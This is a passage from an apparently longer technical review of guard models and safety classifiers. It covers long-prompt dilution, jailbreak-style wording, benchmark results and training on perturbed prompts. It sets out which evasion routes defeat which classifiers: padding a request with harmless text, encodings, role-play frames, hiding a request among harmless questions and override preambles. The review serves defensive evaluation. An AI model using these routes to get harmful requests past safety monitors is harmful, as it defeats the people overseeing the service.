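A classifier can also miss a request because the request falls outside the text it processes. Some encoders accept only a fixed number of tokens and discard the rest. If a pupil pastes in three pages about sports day and then asks for an essay, such an encoder may process only the text about sports day. Changing the classifier's threshold can't fix this, but the service can detect the problem by counting tokens.

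Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, measured how often this happens with the classifier kNNGuard, which compares each input with 50 permitted and 50 prohibited examples. It gives a higher score if the most similar examples are prohibited. One of its two parts uses a small encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens.

In a test of whether answers were supported by a source passage, each input contained the passage, then the question, then the answer. The cutoff removed the question and answer from 61% to 66% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and from all longer inputs. The encoder performed at about chance level on the longest inputs, but it did no better on short inputs that fit within the limit, so the test doesn't show how many errors the cutoff causes.

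The same encoder still detected harmful content fairly well in prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.76 in one test run and 0.81 in the other, where 0.5 is chance. The harmful topic ran throughout these prompts, so the first 256 tokens were usually enough. A short harmful request after a long harmless text would be much harder to detect.

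The other part of kNNGuard reads the whole prompt but uses only the language model's activations at the last token. Its average AUROC fell from 0.74 on short prompts to 0.55 on prompts over 1,000 tokens. When Ronchetti replaced the short reference examples with longer ones, the AUROC recovered to 0.72. Much of the loss therefore came from comparing long prompts with short examples, because activations change with length even when the topic stays the same.

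### Dilution

Dilution means that a harmful passage has less influence on the verdict as the harmless text around it grows. The strongest test comes from Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*. They inserted harmful and harmless texts into Wikipedia passages, at the beginning, at the end or in between, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The texts included both prompts and chatbots' answers. These are the results for five of the 13 guard models:

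| Guard model | FNR, 256 words | FNR, 4,096 words | FNR, 32,768 words | FPR, 256 words | FPR, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 16.3% | 18.7% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict mode) | 12.1% | 20.1% | 66.6% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 33.9% | 74.1% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 44.5% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 7.4% | 1.4% |

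The average false negative rate across all 13 models rose from 24% to 75%. False alarms became rarer for most models. They became much more common for some, such as WildGuard, mainly because those models stopped answering in the required format, which the researchers counted as an error.

To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole space with copies of the harmful text. The average FNR then rose from 15% to only 33%, although the inputs were just as long. Most of the original increase therefore seems to come from dilution. This comparison may understate the effect of length, because repeating the harmful text gives the classifier more evidence than a single copy does.

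Two experiments on six of the models indicate that lost attention is one cause of the misses. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of the input when it produces its verdict. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful text, the FNR fell from 52% to 30%. They also found that attention to the harmful text fell three- to fivefold between the shortest and longest inputs. Increasing it in selected parts of the network lowered the FNR by up to 6.4 percentage points, but this recovered only a small part of the lost detection performance. The same change in randomly chosen parts did not help.

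These results are hard to reconcile with Llama Guard 3's stability in the retrieval study. Chen and colleagues found that its FNR had already risen to 62% at 1,024 words, while She and colleagues found it the most stable of the three Llama Guard models when the prompt included five passages of at least 1,000 characters each. The position of the request may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. In the retrieval study, the request always came last, after the word "Question", so it was easy to find.

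### Averages and maximums

A service can avoid dilution by dividing a prompt into segments and scoring each one separately. It then has to combine the scores into a single verdict, and the two simplest methods fail in opposite ways.

Suppose the pupil's essay request fills one segment and scores 0.93, while each segment about sports day scores 0.05. With $n$ segments in total, the average is

$$\frac{0.93+0.05\,(n-1)}{n}$$

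One added segment is enough to bring the request below a threshold of 0.5, because the average of the two scores is 0.49. The maximum score stays at 0.93 no matter how much text the pupil adds.

But taking the maximum makes a false alarm on a harmless prompt more likely, because any one segment can cause it. If each of $n$ independent segments has a probability $q$ of causing a false alarm, the FPR for the whole prompt is $1-(1-q)^n$. The table uses $q = 1\%$.

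| Segments in the prompt | Average score with one essay request | FPR when using the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 39.5% |

To keep the FPR at 1% with 50 segments, the service would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per segment. That requires a higher threshold, which makes the classifier miss more requests. In real documents, neighbouring segments resemble each other, so false alarms usually increase more slowly than in the table.

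A compromise is to average only the highest scores. When Ronchetti divided long prompts into 256-token windows and averaged the two highest scores, the AUROC of kNNGuard's activation part rose from 0.72 to 0.83 on harmful content. Averaging two windows reduces the influence of a single unusual window, but it also reduces the influence of a request that fits into one window.

### Probes on very long prompts

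The same choice arises when a probe combines the scores of individual tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the prompts by adding whole code repositories to short coding requests or cyberattack requests. The attack requests were at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
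|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average of all tokens (attention probe) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum over tokens (trained as an attention probe) | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum over weighted averages of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

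The researchers trained all but the last probe only on short prompts, and set the thresholds without using long ones. The simple-average probe missed 13.7% of short attacks but nearly all the long ones. The attention probe learns to give more weight to important tokens, but it still missed 87.9% of long attacks, compared with 10.0% of short ones. Hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh the request even if each one has a very small weight.

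For further experiments, the researchers chose the probe that computes a weighted average within each group of ten tokens and takes the maximum over the groups. Averaging reduces the influence of a single unusual token, and taking the maximum prevents text outside the highest-scoring group from diluting the score. Prompted as a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks and flagged 0.7% of the harmless prompts. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.4% of the attacks, so using a language model instead of a probe doesn't guarantee good results on long prompts.

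The attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well as the ten-token method, so a weighted average can work if the probe learns suitable weights. However, training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, because their activations don't fit into the accelerators' memory.

The good probes' results are too close to rank. Nearly all the miss rates correspond to a whole number of missed attacks out of 231, although the paper's dataset table lists 1,718 attacks. If there were 231, the chosen probe missed seven, and the Wilson interval for its miss rate is 1.5% to 6.1%. The harmless prompts were all about code, so the false alarm rates may not apply to other long documents.

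### Requiring several windows to agree

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to reduce the false alarms that come from relying on a few high-scoring tokens. Their probe scores a conversation as the main model writes its answer. It averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens, and during training it uses the mean of the $K$ highest window scores:

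$$z=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in \mathcal{T}_K}\bar z_t$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the score of the window ending at token $t$, and $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of $K$ windows with the highest scores. The formula gives the maximum window score when $K$ is 1 and the average when $K$ equals the number of windows. The researchers got better results with $K=8$ than with 4 or 16.

They also added a training penalty for harmless conversations in which a few windows score very differently from the rest, so that the probe learns not to react to isolated words. Extending the penalty to harmful conversations generally made the results worse, because harmful content can appear in separate places, so uneven scores can be correct.

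He and colleagues compared the probe with an earlier method from Anthropic that gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows. Their main measure, log-space AUROC, summarises how many harmful conversations a probe catches at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. On biology conversations, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, the earlier method scored 65.4%. Averaging the top eight windows raised this to 78.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 82.2%. The gains were smaller in chemistry, where the corresponding scores were 78.9%, 81.0% and 81.7%.

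The formula alone doesn't require the windows that agree to contain evidence from different parts of the conversation. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens and can all contain the same word.

False alarms also remain a problem in long, harmless technical conversations, where many windows can have fairly high scores. The new probe did better than the earlier method on 448 harmless prompts written around alarming biological terms, with both main models tested, but all the probes did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests.

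The researchers did not test diluting a harmful request with harmless text, though they name this as a possible attack. Averaging eight windows could make a very short request harder to detect than taking the maximum would, because some of the windows might contain little or none of the request.

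## What happens when a prompt is written like a jailbreak?

A classifier that has learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak makes both kinds of error. It flags harmless prompts that use the form, and it misses harmful prompts in plain language. To detect this, a tester needs prompts of four kinds, shown here for the homework helper:

| | Plain form | Jailbreak-style form |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | "What caused the French Revolution?" | "You are a pirate captain. Tell me what caused the French Revolution." |
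| Prohibited | "Write me an essay on the French Revolution to hand in." | "You are a pirate captain. Write me an essay on the French Revolution to hand in." |

A classifier that reacted only to role-play would flag both prompts in the right-hand column and neither in the left-hand one, so it would misclassify half the prompts. But it would get a perfect score on a test set with only plain permitted prompts and jailbreak-style prohibited ones.

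Within each column, the share of prohibited prompts flagged minus the share of permitted prompts flagged measures how much the request itself affects the verdict:

$$\text{gap}=(1-\text{FNR})-\text{FPR}$$

In both columns, the gap is 100 percentage points for a perfect classifier and zero for one that responds only to form.

Two datasets from the Allen Institute for AI brought this four-cell design into guard-model training in 2024. WildJailbreak contains machine-written prompts of all four kinds, and the data for the guard model WildGuard also includes both harmful and harmless prompts in plain and jailbreak-style wording.

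### Specialised products in early 2025

BELLS, a benchmark that Mariaccia and colleagues published in July 2025, applies the design to products on the market. It has 990 plain prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak-style prompts from three families. Syntactic jailbreaks change the characters of a request, for example by encoding it. Narrative jailbreaks put the request in a role-play or story, and generative jailbreaks use a language model to rewrite it repeatedly. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2025, so most of the systems tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

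The paper's main results table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. A second table gives each system's detection rate on plain harmful prompts in eleven categories. Those rates average 66.5% for Lakera Guard, 0.6% for LLM Guard and 75.4% for DeepSeek V3. In the main table, the column headed as adversarial has 66.5%, 0.2% and 76.4% for the same systems, while the other column has 77.8%, 79.9% and 60.5%. CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*, the results page of the French centre behind the benchmark, labels the same figures the other way round from the paper. With the headings corrected, the results for eight of the systems are:

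| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Jailbreak-style harmful prompts caught | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
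| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

With the headings corrected, LLM Guard catches most jailbreaks and almost no plain requests, the opposite of what the printed headings indicate. The correction doesn't change the paper's overall score, because that score gives the two detection rates equal weight.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are mainly jailbreak and injection detectors, which is partly why they miss plainly worded harmful questions. Mariaccia and colleagues included them because a service has to deal with every kind of misuse. But even among jailbreaks, the products detected some forms much better than others. Prompt Guard caught 79.0% of the narrative jailbreaks but only 0.7% of the syntactic ones. NeMo caught 98.3% of the syntactic jailbreaks and 25.6% of the generative ones, although the generative figure comes from only 60 prompts.

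The false positive rates in the table cover only plain prompts. CeSIA reports that LLM Guard flagged 80% of the harmless prompts written in jailbreak style, about the same share as it flagged of the harmful ones. For NeMo, the gap between the shares of harmful and harmless prompts flagged fell from 68 percentage points on plain prompts to 7 on jailbreak-style ones. Lakera Guard's gap fell from 55 points to 12. GPT-4's fell from 83 to 54, which implies that it flagged roughly a third of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. These false alarms do not lower a system's overall score, because the researchers considered the correct verdict on such prompts too ambiguous.

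### The same requests in nine forms

The successor to BELLS counts a harmless request as harmless whatever its form. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, put 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests into nine jailbreak-style forms each, which gave them 6,406 usable prompts. They ran these on five dedicated jailbreak and injection detectors and 14 general language models. Some of the systems also took a separate test on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless plain prompts, so all four cells are available for them:

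| System | Plain: harmful caught | Plain: harmless flagged | Jailbreak style: harmful caught | Jailbreak style: harmless flagged | Gap, plain | Gap, jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 83.4% | 7.4% | 93 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 0.3% | 84.4% | 7.8% | 89 | 77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 1.8% | 65 | 61 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4% | 0.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% | 90 | 58 |
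| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 74.8% | 40.7% | 91 | 34 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 85.7% | 53.6% | 69 | 32 |

Performance on plain prompts poorly predicts performance on jailbreak-style ones. Ministral 3B, a general model with three billion parameters, does slightly better than GPT-5.2 on plain prompts, but on jailbreak-style prompts its gap is about as small as Lakera Guard's. Jailbreak-style wording hardly affects Claude Haiku 4.5, which misses over a third of the harmful prompts in either form. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the plain set includes hate speech and prompts from other datasets that the researchers did not turn into jailbreaks.

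The form of the jailbreak makes a large difference. These are the median results for four of the nine:

| Form | Detectors: harmful caught | Detectors: harmless flagged | General models: harmful caught | General models: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, authority and similar frames | 70.5% | 70.0% | 85.9% | 16.8% |
| Structured data formats | 89.4% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 43.5% |
| Encodings | 54.7% | 43.0% | 91.4% | 2.1% |
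| Request placed among harmless questions | 6.5% | 5.0% | 89.4% | 1.0% |

Role-play and similar framings give the clearest evidence that detectors respond to how a request is worded. PIGuard, one of the dedicated detectors, flagged 91.3% of the harmful requests framed this way and 94.0% of the harmless ones, so its flags on these prompts are almost no help in telling whether a request is harmful. GPT-5.2 flagged 95.0% of the harmful requests and 19.0% of the harmless ones.

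When harmless questions surround the request, little about the prompt's form looks suspicious, and most of the detectors let it through. Lakera Guard and LLM Guard caught more of these prompts but also flagged 49% and 62% of the harmless versions, respectively.

The general models also had trouble with structured formats, flagging a median of 43.5% of the harmless requests. Some of these prompts include an instruction to ignore the model's rules, so whether they should be flagged depends on the service's policy on override attempts. The same is true of the harmless text that GLiGuard flagged after an override preamble. It is still possible to judge the request separately from its format, since GPT-5 mini caught 92.9% of the harmful requests and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones.

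Among the general models, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the harmless encoded prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 81% of them, apparently because it treated the encoding itself as a warning sign. With one visual form of obfuscation, 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful requests. The other two, LLM Guard and PIGuard, caught at least half but also flagged at least 88% of the harmless requests.

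A detector can also do well on well-known jailbreaks and poorly on others. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of 1,364 jailbreaks that other researchers had collected from the internet. It caught about 18% overall on the nine new forms, calculated from its results for each form. The public prompts may resemble its training data. They also include no verified harmless prompts, so they can't be used to measure how much the detector relies on form.

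Waibl and colleagues report a median false positive rate of 50.4% for the detectors and 14.2% for the general models on harmless jailbreak-style prompts across three datasets. One dataset wraps a single harmless sentence in 836 different ways, so it is weak evidence about other requests. Without it, the medians are about 44% and 14%, so the difference doesn't depend on that one sentence.

### Harmless prompts in WildGuardTest

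WildGuard's test set, WildGuardTest, includes 455 harmless prompts written in jailbreak style. Silverstein, Golub and colleagues used the test set in *SusFactor* to compare their classifier, also called SusFactor, with others. SusFactor is an encoder with 560 million parameters from 0DIN, a company that pays security researchers for new jailbreaks. By July 2026, 0DIN was offering it to companies that run language models (Golub and Silverstein 2026, *Bring 0DIN Defense to LiteLLM in Five Minutes*).

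| Classifier | Plain harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreak-style harmless prompts flagged | All harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.0% | 5.7% | 34.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 2.4% | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 1.4% | 18.9% | 72.4% |
| SusFactor | 1.0% | 24.2% | 25.6% |
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 0.4% | 50.6% | 68.8% |

The table leaves out OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services because their false alarm rates for the two groups are inconsistent with the overall rates in the paper.

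The jailbreak style multiplied false alarms for every classifier in the table. ProtectAI's detector had the lowest false alarm rate on plain harmless prompts and the highest on jailbreak-style ones, so a test with only plain prompts would have ranked it best on this measure. SusFactor flagged almost a quarter of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, even though its training data included 25,000 such prompts from WildJailbreak, which come from the same distribution as the test. WildGuard had a similar advantage, since the prompts come from the test set for its own training data.

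The developer ran this comparison itself, but the result on this measure doesn't favour its product. Silverstein and colleagues got a better result for SusFactor on JailbreakBench, which includes 100 plainly worded harmless requests on topics similar to those of its harmful ones. WildGuard flagged 45% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for SusFactor. WildGuard seems to respond more to a prompt's topic, while SusFactor responds more to the way it is written.

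### Guard models under ten attack strategies

Most of these comparisons cover only a few guard models or fairly old ones. In *TRACE* (August 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested 18 guard models, including several recent ones. They used 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts come from a collection that applies ten attack strategies to requests in nine risk categories, and the harmless ones come from real chatbot conversations.

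| Guard model | F1, all prompts | F1, encoded prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 43.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 48.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 88.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 87.0% | 15.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5% | 49.4% |

Over half of the prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 70%. Five of the 18 models score below that, including Llama Guard 4. PolyGuard 8B, the best model, misses 9.6% of the harmful prompts and flags 9.1% of the harmless ones.

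Encoding lowered performance more than any other strategy. WildGuard scored 0%, meaning it caught none of the encoded prompts labelled unsafe. The higher scores on encoded prompts are less impressive than they look, because both sizes of ShieldGemma scored 47.3%, apparently by flagging every prompt, and no model beat that by more than 8 points.

If ShieldGemma did flag everything, its score also implies that only about 31% of the encoded prompts are labeled "unsafe", although they all began as harmful requests. Wu and colleagues took most of their labels from a majority vote of three language models, which may have failed to decode some of the text. Correctly flagging such a prompt would then count as a false alarm. The results show that most guard models can't reliably judge encoded requests, but they don't give a trustworthy error rate.

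TRACE also doesn't deliberately include harmless requests written in the ten attack forms. Because its harmless prompts are mostly ordinary conversation, a guard model can raise its score by detecting the form of an attack. A model that scores high on TRACE could therefore still flag many harmless role-play prompts.

### General capability or specialised training?

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded from the first BELLS results that detecting varied misuse requires the general capabilities of a large language model. All six general models scored higher overall than the five specialised products, and NeMo, the best of those products, was GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions. A plausible reason is that a classifier must be able to decode an encoded request, or work out what the user wants within a role-play, to judge more than the prompt's form.

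Several small specialised models are evidence against the broad version of this claim. In the TRACE results, YuFeng-XGuard (0.6 billion parameters) scores higher than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (20 billion) and far higher than Llama Guard 4 (12 billion). On the plain prompts of Waibl and colleagues, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, while GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of the harmful prompts. The smaller HaloGuard also misses very few harmful English prompts, but it flags over a fifth of the permitted ones.

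Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 74.0% of the plain harmful prompts, but that figure partly reflects the one-line instruction that every general model received. In a separate trial, longer instructions raised its accuracy by 10 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.2's.

General capability may still matter, even though these guard models are small. They are fine-tuned language models, so they start with a good deal of general ability, and their developers trained YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million examples and Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million. Wu and colleagues found that guards built on Alibaba's Qwen models usually did better than guards of similar size built on other models. The guards also differ in training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the training data.

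More capable general models don't consistently catch more jailbreaks either. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models, each with a newer or larger model and an older or smaller one from the same family. In five pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms on jailbreak-style prompts, but in three of those five it caught fewer harmful ones. For example, Ministral 3B had an average false positive rate of 29.3% and caught 74.4% of the jailbreaks, while Ministral 14B had an average false positive rate of 9.7% and caught 68.3%.

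Specialised training has a clearer advantage in detecting prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while the best general model caught 69.2% of injections. However, the researchers told the general models to look for harmful content, and an injection doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. Telling them to look for injections might have narrowed the difference.

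The only specialised models that Waibl and colleagues tested on their jailbreak-style prompts were detectors built to look for attacks, not broad guard models such as Qwen3Guard or WildGuard. However, their prompts included 210 harmless ones from WildJailbreak that resemble those in WildGuardTest, which allows an indirect comparison. GPT-5.2 flagged 32.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts and Mistral Large 3 flagged 1.4%, while WildGuard flagged 8.6% of the similar prompts in WildGuardTest. A specialised model with seven billion parameters can therefore raise fewer false alarms on such prompts than a much more capable general model. But WildGuard was trained on prompts of this kind, and its rate on unfamiliar jailbreak forms could be much higher.

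## How are synthetic perturbed prompts made for training?

Developers try to reduce these errors by training classifiers on reworded prompts. Writing and labelling enough of them by hand would take too long, so a language model or a simple program usually produces them. The details vary, but the general method is:

1. Write a policy that lists prohibited and permitted kinds of request.
2. Generate original prompts, or seeds, of both kinds.
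3. Perturb both kinds of seed in the same ways.
4. Check that each variant still deserves its seed's label.
5. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
6. Put each seed and all its variants in the same data split, either training or test.
7. Train the classifier and choose its threshold on prompts kept out of training.

The fourth step matters mainly for variants written by a language model, since a simple change such as capital letters leaves the request intact.

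Two projects from 2024 used parts of this method. *HarmAug* (2024) describes a 435-million-parameter guard model trained to copy a larger one, partly on newly generated harmful requests. Its F1 was comparable to that of models with more than seven billion parameters.

In *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024) used a program to add random words and symbols to the end of every training prompt, harmful or harmless. They called the resulting data BAND (Bot Adversarial Noisy Dialogue). When they perturbed the test prompts the same way, the average F1 of a classifier trained without BAND fell from 73.9% to 60.4%. A classifier trained with BAND scored 73.5% on the original prompts and 73.4% on the perturbed ones.

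One of their test sets, AdvBench, has only harmful prompts, so its F1 scores can be converted into miss rates. The random endings raised the first classifier's miss rate there from about 14% to 73%, while the second classifier missed nothing. Each classifier was trained only once, and the test endings were of the same kind as the training ones.

### One pair from policy to training data

A paired counterfactual is a harmful prompt and a harmless one that share a topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent. To make one for the homework helper, the school starts with its rule against writing essays for pupils to hand in. It also lists the permitted requests that look most similar, such as help with planning an essay or feedback on a pupil's own draft. A language model then writes one prompt that breaks the rule and one that is permitted, and the school perturbs both.

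| Version | Prohibited | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | "write me a 500 word essay on the french revolution for tmrw" | "help me plan a 500 word essay on the french revolution for tmrw" |
| Capital letters | "WRITE ME A 500 WORD ESSAY ON THE FRENCH REVOLUTION FOR TMRW" | "HELP ME PLAN A 500 WORD ESSAY ON THE FRENCH REVOLUTION FOR TMRW" |
| Role-play | "you are a pirate captain. write me a 500 word essay on the french revolution for tmrw" | "you are a pirate captain. help me plan a 500 word essay on the french revolution for tmrw" |

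The word "essay", the topic, the length and the sloppy spelling appear in both the prohibited and the permitted prompts, so the classifier has to use the difference between "write me" and "help me plan". But if every prohibited prompt in the data began with "write me", the classifier might rely on that phrase alone and flag "write me three quiz questions on the french revolution", which the school permits. The school therefore needs many pairs with different wording, including some in which the permitted prompt begins with "write me".

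During the label check, the school might find a twin labelled as permitted that reads "show me a good 500 word essay on the french revolution". A pupil could hand in the answer, so the school should relabel or discard this prompt. It should also remove near-copies, such as a second version of the prohibited seed with "pls" at the end. The six prompts in the table then go into the same split.

### Why variants of one seed must stay together

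Suppose the school has 1,000 seeds and nine variants of each, and picks 10% of these 10,000 prompts at random for testing. The chance that all nine other versions of a given test prompt are also in the test set is about $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. Almost every test prompt therefore has at least one other version in the training data.

A classifier can do well on such a test by memorizing topics. If the data contained an essay request about the French Revolution and a permitted question about volcanoes, with no twin for either, a classifier could learn to flag the French Revolution and allow volcanoes. It would classify every variant of those two seeds correctly, but what it learned would not help it classify prompts about the Black Death.

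Suppose the trained classifier gets 99% of prompts right when they come from seeds it saw in training, but 80% when they come from new seeds. With a random split, its measured error rate is 1%. If the school keeps all of a seed's variants in the same set, either training or test, the measured error rate is 20%, which is a better estimate for pupils who ask about new topics.

*HaloGuard 1.0* keeps a prompt, its twin, and all their variants and translations in the same split. The paper argues that if a harmful prompt were in the training set and its harmless twin in the test set, the score would measure topic recognition. But that arrangement alone should lower the score, because a classifier that relied on the topic would wrongly flag the twin. The score is inflated when variants with the same label appear in both sets. The paper doesn't measure how large this effect is in its data.

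Splitting the data by seed prompt still leaves the same kinds of perturbation in the training and test sets. A classifier that does well on this test has learned to handle new requests in a style it was trained on, such as a pirate's voice, but it may fail on kinds of perturbation it has never seen.

### Why both sides need the same perturbations

If the school perturbs only prohibited prompts, the perturbation itself becomes evidence that a prompt is prohibited. Suppose 30% of prohibited training prompts have a role-play frame but only 1% of permitted ones do. A classifier that learns these frequencies will multiply the odds that a prompt is prohibited by

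$$\frac{P(\text{role-play}\mid\text{prohibited})}{P(\text{role-play}\mid\text{permitted})}=\frac{0.30}{0.01}=30$$

The plain question "What caused the French Revolution?" scored 0.04, or odds of 1 to 24. Adding a role-play frame multiplies those odds by 30 because the frame is 30 times as common in prohibited training prompts as in permitted ones. The score rises to 0.56, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags a permitted question. This calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated and that the frame is independent of the other evidence. If the frame were equally common in both sets of prompts, the score would stay at 0.04. Adding a few role-play prompts to the permitted set isn't enough, because the effect depends on how often the frame appears in each set.

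An early version of HaloGuard had this problem with languages because its training data included translations of only the harmful prompts. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless counterparts as well.

That correction didn't remove the frequent false alarms in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. One-sided translation can't explain them, because harmful prompts make up a smaller share of the final data in those languages than in English (45.4%). The language alone should therefore make a classifier slightly less likely to flag a prompt.

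The BAND project also produced one-sided data. Kim and colleagues trained another classifier on endings that they had partly optimised to disrupt language models. They added these endings only to AdvBench prompts, which are all harmful, so the classifier could learn to flag the endings themselves. None of the attacks with such endings got past this classifier and the main model behind it. But the attack test contained no harmless prompts with the same endings, so it couldn't measure the false alarms that such training would probably cause.

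### The recipe for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published a full version of the method in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team trained two sets of classifiers, which preceded the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues presented a year later. The first was for a public contest in which people tried to get past the classifiers, and the second was an improved set that covers only chemical weapons.

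The recipe starts with a constitution, a written list of prohibited and permitted content. For the improved classifiers, the permitted list has three parts:

- ordinary chemistry, such as fermentation and soap production
- ordinary requests on other subjects, such as how to make a sandwich
- harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as counterfeiting money

The last part is on the list of permitted content because this classifier is meant to detect only requests about chemical weapons. Without such examples, it could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

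A language model writes prompts for each category, and a second step filters out any refusals it writes instead. Without this filter, a refusal such as "I can't help with that" would enter the data with the wrong label.

The researchers then make more versions of the prompts by translating them, paraphrasing them, applying known jailbreak techniques and changing the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the main model before a conversation). They also combine these changes. For the contest version, they perturbed both harmful and harmless examples.

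The input classifier is also trained on a large pool of harmless prompts from outside contractors. These represent more ordinary requests than the constitution-based prompts, from which the classifier learns where the boundary lies on particular topics.

Coded communication is a deliberate exception to equal treatment. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a code with the main model, whatever the code conceals. Because the policy prohibits the coded form itself, a classifier that learns to flag that form is working as intended.

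For the contest version, the researchers also added attacks that a language model composed from descriptions of known techniques, and found that these improved the classifiers. They left this data out of the chemical-weapons version because preliminary experiments showed that its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the prohibited categories.

To check the prompts in their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues gave the original and the transformed prompt to a model that doesn't refuse, and discarded the transformed prompt if its answer had too little in common with the original's. This is a stronger check than asking a model whether two prompts mean the same, because it detects requests that the transformation has made unintelligible. However, it takes more compute and doesn't show whether a change of stated purpose should have changed the verdict.

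### What each ingredient contributes

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove one ingredient, train again and compare the results. Sharma and colleagues ran several.

| Ingredient | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts written from the constitution | Left them all out but kept the general pool | Robustness was more than 40% higher with them than without |
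| Parts of the permitted list | Left out one of the three at a time | Performance fell each time, most clearly for output classifiers |
| Amount of training data | Trained on smaller portions | More data gave substantially better results |
| Number of transformations | Used fewer kinds | More kinds generally gave better results |
| Starting model | Used models already trained to be harmless | Results were worse than with an untuned model |

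In the first result, harmless examples helped the classifier catch more harmful prompts by allowing a lower threshold. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold to keep false alarms under fixed limits, so it can be lowered when harmless prompts score lower. Among the homework helper's original eight prompts, two permitted ones scored 0.45 and 0.60. To avoid flagging them, the school had to set a threshold that missed two of the four prohibited prompts. If training on more permitted essay questions lowered both permitted prompts' scores to 0.20, the school could lower the threshold to 0.25 and catch all four prohibited prompts, the lowest of which scored 0.30.

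The researchers don't specify whether the gain of more than 40% is in percentage points or relative to the lower figure.

The result for transformations is the most relevant to rewording, but it compares only how many transformations were used and doesn't identify which ones help. Most of the gain might come from translation, paraphrase, or neither. The experiment used a quarter of the full training data, and the benefit could be larger or smaller with more data. None of the ablations compares perturbing both harmful and harmless prompts with perturbing only the harmful ones.

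Starting models trained for harmlessness probably give poor results because the policy they have already learned conflicts with the new one. In the researchers' example, a model that has learned to treat all discussion of explosives as harmful has to unlearn part of that before it can apply a narrower rule.

### How HaloGuard 1.0 extends the recipe

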